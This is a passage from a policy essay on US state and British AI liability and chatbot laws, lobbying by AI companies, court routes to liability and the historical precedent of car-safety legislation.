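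Illinois set the same maximums. Since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the penalty for a first violation cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois added yearly audits, but the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court could ask whether the plan was good enough.

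The Illinois bill also seems to have lost a liability rule. In April, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) described the bill as making developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Summaries of the final law do not mention this rule, and *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (National Law Review) reports that only the attorney general can bring civil enforcement actions.

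### Where the right to sue survived

Legislators were more willing to allow lawsuits over chatbots. By June 2026, 11 states had chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the total as 12 but names the same 11. California and New York had passed their first such laws in 2025, so the other nine states followed in the first half of 2026. The laws typically require operators to tell users they are talking to AI, refer those who mention suicide to a crisis service, and give minors extra protection.

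Most of these laws rely on officials for enforcement. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Washington's lets private parties sue, and Oregon's adds statutory damages. These are sums set by law that a plaintiff can recover without proving the size of the loss. New Hampshire's Republican-sponsored law also lets affected people sue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026).

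Tennessee may have passed the strictest law. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the state made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and allowed private suits for $150,000. Engine lobbies for start-ups, and neither count of chatbot laws includes Tennessee. But both counts also omit New Hampshire, so the omission does not prove Engine wrong.

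Adam's Law, a California statute named after Adam Raine, imposes the most detailed duties. Before releasing a companion chatbot that children can use, an operator must assess its risks and document measures to reduce them. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* adds that the default settings must limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Operators must also notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm.

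A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. According to a California State Senate release from the bill's sponsor, this right covers the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections and harmful outputs. If a chatbot company failed to warn parents, as the Raines say OpenAI did, a family could now argue that the company broke a statute, instead of having to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have warned them. The family would still need to prove that the violation harmed their child.

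An early 2026 version of New York's chatbot bill let individuals sue for damages, according to BillTrack50, but legislators removed that right. The law Governor Hochul signed in October has no private right of action, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026). The law's substantive rules are still strict, including a ban on chatbots claiming a personal relationship with a child. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the measure the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country.

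AB 316 is the only law in the table that concerns liability for AI in general. It prevents anyone who develops, alters or uses AI from escaping liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously (Governor of California, 2025). In a case like Scott Winters's, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that ChatGPT had produced the medical advice on its own, but Winters would still have to prove negligence or a defect. None of the other laws would help him much, because he was an adult asking about his health.

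Liability provisions therefore became law alongside disclosure requirements, but mostly for one kind of product. It is too early to know how well these laws work, because New York's two laws and Colorado's replacement law apply from January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin a year later.

### How Colorado lost its duty of care

Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring or lending. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and on April 27 the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general had also promised not to enforce the act while its replacement was pending.

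Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement on May 14. It eliminates the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law instead sets rules on transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights. These rules apply when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

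If an employer's software unfairly rejected older applicants, the attorney general could have penalised the employer under the original act for failing to take reasonable care to prevent it. Under the law that replaced it, the employer mainly owes applicants information and certain rights over the decision. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law also voids contract clauses that would make another company cover the cost of a firm's own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

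### Low salience

If liability bills fail because few voters care about AI, bills on the subjects that attract the most attention should do best. The chatbot laws fit this explanation well. News coverage of teenagers' deaths gave legislators a reason to act that they lacked for most other AI harms, and Adam's Law passed the California Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Colorado's duty of care concerned discrimination by software, which has no equally well-known victim, and legislators repealed it.

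Low salience among voters seems to affect how strict an AI law is more than whether legislators pass one. The three frontier-model laws passed even though few voters rank catastrophic risk among their main concerns. But low salience cannot explain why California kept families' right to sue while New York dropped it, because both legislatures were responding to the same worry in the same year. New York's legislature passed its bill unanimously, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

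Politicians can also keep an issue obscure. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg criticize Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, for holding nine forums on AI in private in 2023. They argue that the press and public therefore didn't understand the proposals, and that this contributed to the failure of several bipartisan bills. Open hearings would probably have helped the public follow the debate. But the Raines' testimony in September 2025 was public and widely reported, and the liability bill that followed it never reached a vote.

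### Lobbying and veto points

Companies that would pay under a liability law have a strong reason to lobby, and they have been spending more on it. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million in federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. Together they add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight put the total at $7.5 million, a difference Infobae attributes to the companies' accounting methods.

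Anthropic had reported spending about $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). But Meta alone spent $5.1 million in that quarter, nearly as much as the three AI companies' combined record. The watchdog estimates that the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, less than a third of what the super PAC Leading the Future raised for the 2026 elections.

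Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that a company's spending does not show whether it got what it wanted or which side it took on a particular clause. Anthropic supported the Illinois audit bill and helped to fund Public First, so an advocate quoted by Infobae was wrong to say that all the money was on the side of no regulation. These spending figures also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where legislators wrote all the laws in the table.

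The states' records provide better evidence. New York removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after the industry opposed it, according to a Transformer article quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). WTOP News reports that New York kept a single audit for companies that become large enough to be covered, so the requirement may have been reduced rather than removed. In Colorado, technology companies warned during several years of negotiation that the original act would drive business away, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

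Governors often decided what became law. Besides SB 1047, Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025. That bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm. The state Senate had already removed provisions that drew opposition, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). Arizona's governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill in 2026. Hochul got much of what she wanted without a veto because legislators knew she could use one.

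Adam's Law fits this explanation poorly, since it imposed costly duties on chatbot companies and let families sue. OpenAI publicly supported it on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). By then opposition would have achieved little, and OpenAI was defending itself against the Raines in court, so its support is weak evidence that it welcomed the right to sue. Still, the law shows that legislators can impose liability on a powerful industry when the victims are children.

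### Disclosure in place of liability

Legislators can respond to public concern with a law that costs companies less than liability would. California enacted SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Colorado replaced a duty of care with notice requirements, and New York replaced a ban on releasing dangerous models with reporting duties. Illinois required audits but did not enact the liability for harm to children that Munis had described. Politicians in all four states could claim to have acted on AI without making it easier for injured people to recover money.

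Of the four explanations, this one fits the frontier-model laws best. It also helps explain why companies accepted them, since a company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill, and on the day the House passed it, OpenAI published a safety framework designed to match the three states' requirements.

The chatbot laws suggest that passing a mild law doesn't necessarily prevent a stronger one later. SB 243 set basic rules in California in 2025. A year later, Adam's Law replaced that law's rules for minors with much stricter ones, including the independent audits that legislators had dropped from SB 243. Over the same period, New York moved from requiring disclosures and crisis referrals to banning unsafe features, though it did not provide for private lawsuits either time. Pluribus News reported that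 New York's first companion law omitted a proposal to make companies liable for chatbots that promote self-harm.

Disclosure laws do not appear to have satisfied the public. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI did not fall between early 2026 and summer 2026, although several states had acted in between. The surveys were national, so they could have missed a fall in demand for regulation within those states. The laws may also have satisfied legislators rather than voters, since a legislator who has passed one AI bill may feel less need to fight for another.

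### Agreement without a rule

Polls leave open who should pay and for what, so legislators who agree with the majority that companies should be held responsible for harm can write very different laws. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that most chatbot bills gave enforcement powers to attorneys general, a significant subset let people sue, and a few imposed liability that companies could not disclaim.

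When public demand is vague, it is easier to remove a provision without voters noticing. A voter who wants AI companies to be accountable could be pleased with New York's chatbot law, which has large penalties and a long list of banned features, without realizing that an injured child's family cannot use it. The same voter might be satisfied to read that the RAISE Act penalizes violations, even though the penalties were cut to a tenth of their original size.

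But demand for families' right to sue was fairly specific, since the Institute for Family Studies poll that found nine-to-one support named particular kinds of harm to children. New York removed this right anyway, while California enacted it. The frontier-model laws passed despite vague demand, since hardly any voters could have told a pollster which safety reports they wanted. Legislators seem able to act without detailed instructions from the public when experts and companies agree on the details.

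These explanations overlap, so their effects can't be separated precisely. In Colorado, for example, industry opposition may have persuaded legislators to substitute disclosure, and low salience may have made that safe. Comparing California and New York is more useful because the subject, the year and the public mood were similar. The comparison suggests that decisions by particular legislators and governors mattered a great deal, although it is unclear from the available accounts who removed the right to sue in New York.

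### Whether three years is long enough

The gap between polls and statutes may exist partly because the polls are recent. In September 2023, AIPI published a poll in which 73% of voters favoured liability, so Congress has had little more than three years to respond. Car safety law took far longer. Motor vehicles killed more than 30,000 Americans in most years of the 1930s, but Congress did not pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act until 1966.

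Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in late 1965, accused carmakers of neglecting safety. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired detectives to investigate him. The scandal helped to produce a general federal safety law, which Congress had not passed despite decades of deaths. Both houses passed safety bills without a dissenting vote that summer, and President Johnson signed the Act in September.

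The Act told federal officials to set safety standards for new cars. It did not give injured people a new right to sue, but it stated that meeting a standard did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. Judges had been developing that liability since *MacPherson v. Buick* in 1916. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must take reasonable care to design cars that do not needlessly worsen injuries in a collision. If AI law follows the same course, Congress may eventually pass safety standards and leave liability to the courts. One precedent cannot show how long this would take, and AI has caused far fewer deaths than cars had by 1966.

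Popular proposals also fail on many other subjects. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. At that rate, even a very popular liability bill would be more likely to fail than pass, and the four years since AIPI's poll will not end until September 2027. The lack of a federal law is therefore weak evidence that public opinion has less influence on AI policy than on other issues.

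Public opinion might instead matter by stopping companies from getting legal protection. In Illinois, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for AI disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had only to publish a safety plan and not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore have protected negligent developers, but only when the harm was that large.

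Anthropic opposed the bill, and law professors told Munis that its standard was far too lenient. In May OpenAI told the state Senate that it did not support the shield and had been silent about it in earlier testimony. OpenAI clearly retreated, but the role of public opinion is uncertain. The criticism came mainly from experts, journalists and a competitor, and the experts Munis interviewed had thought the bill unlikely to pass anyway. Public hostility to AI companies may have made the shield more embarrassing to defend, and it may have had the same effect on the federal moratorium in 2025.

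### The courts as a second route

Courts can also hold companies liable without a new statute, through negligence and product liability claims like those against OpenAI. Public opinion can influence these cases through jurors and elected attorneys general, even though legislators don't vote on them.

Section 230 blocks most suits over users' posts, so plaintiffs began to sue social media companies over the design of their platforms. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash argued that Snapchat's speed filter had encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because it concerned a feature Snap had designed, not a message someone had posted. In 2023 a federal judge overseeing hundreds of suits over teenagers' use of social media rejected some design claims but let others proceed, including claims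 about weak parental controls.

Schonander and MacCarthy note that more recent decisions on addictive design and child exploitation have relied on the same distinction. In August 2026 one of the largest social media companies settled with 47 states, Washington, D.C., and several territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. No AI liability statute has yet cost a company nearly as much. The company also agreed to change its platform to protect young users.

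Schonander and MacCarthy write that Section 230 is generally thought not to cover generative AI, because a company's own model helps produce the content. This may make AI companies easier to sue than social media companies, but plaintiffs still face the other obstacles in *Garcia* and *Winters*, such as having to show that a chatbot is a product.

Legislators can also strengthen liability through the courts without creating a new kind of lawsuit. California's AB 2, part of the same package as Adam's Law, increases what a child can recover from a large social media company under existing negligence law. According to the California State Senate analysis, damages are $5,000 to $1 million per violation or three times the child's actual damages, whichever is greater. The bill's author agreed that the law would expire after eight years. A similar law for AI would avoid most disputes about what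 duty companies owe, since courts would continue to decide that.

Lawsuits are an imperfect substitute for statutes. They take years, a settlement like the one in *Garcia* sets no precedent, and judges in different states may disagree. A state attorney general can obtain changes for everyone, but may settle for less than the victims want. Still, counting only new statutes understates the legal responsibility AI companies already face.

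### Britain

British opinion is at least as favourable to regulation as American opinion. In one survey, 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% worried that the government would put its relationship with technology companies ahead of the public. Yet by December 2026 Britain had no general AI statute, and the government had not introduced a bill to create one.

On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British bill, which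 a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A global agreement could reach companies that British law cannot easily control, but it could take years and would not by itself let an injured person sue.

Veto points explain less in Britain than in the United States. Labour has had a large majority in the House of Commons since 2024, so a determined government could probably pass an AI bill without other parties' help. Its decision to wait seems mainly a matter of priorities, which fits the issue's low salience, although ministers may also fear driving away investment. Vague demand explains the lack of a liability law better than the lack of a regulator. The 89% supported a fairly definite institution, whereas YouGov's British question on liability left open whether victims should have to prove carelessness.

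Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who had viewed large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide on social media, died in 2017, and her father campaigned for stricter rules. In 2023, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which gives platforms duties to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces those duties and can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, but the Act does not give victims a general right to sue for damages.
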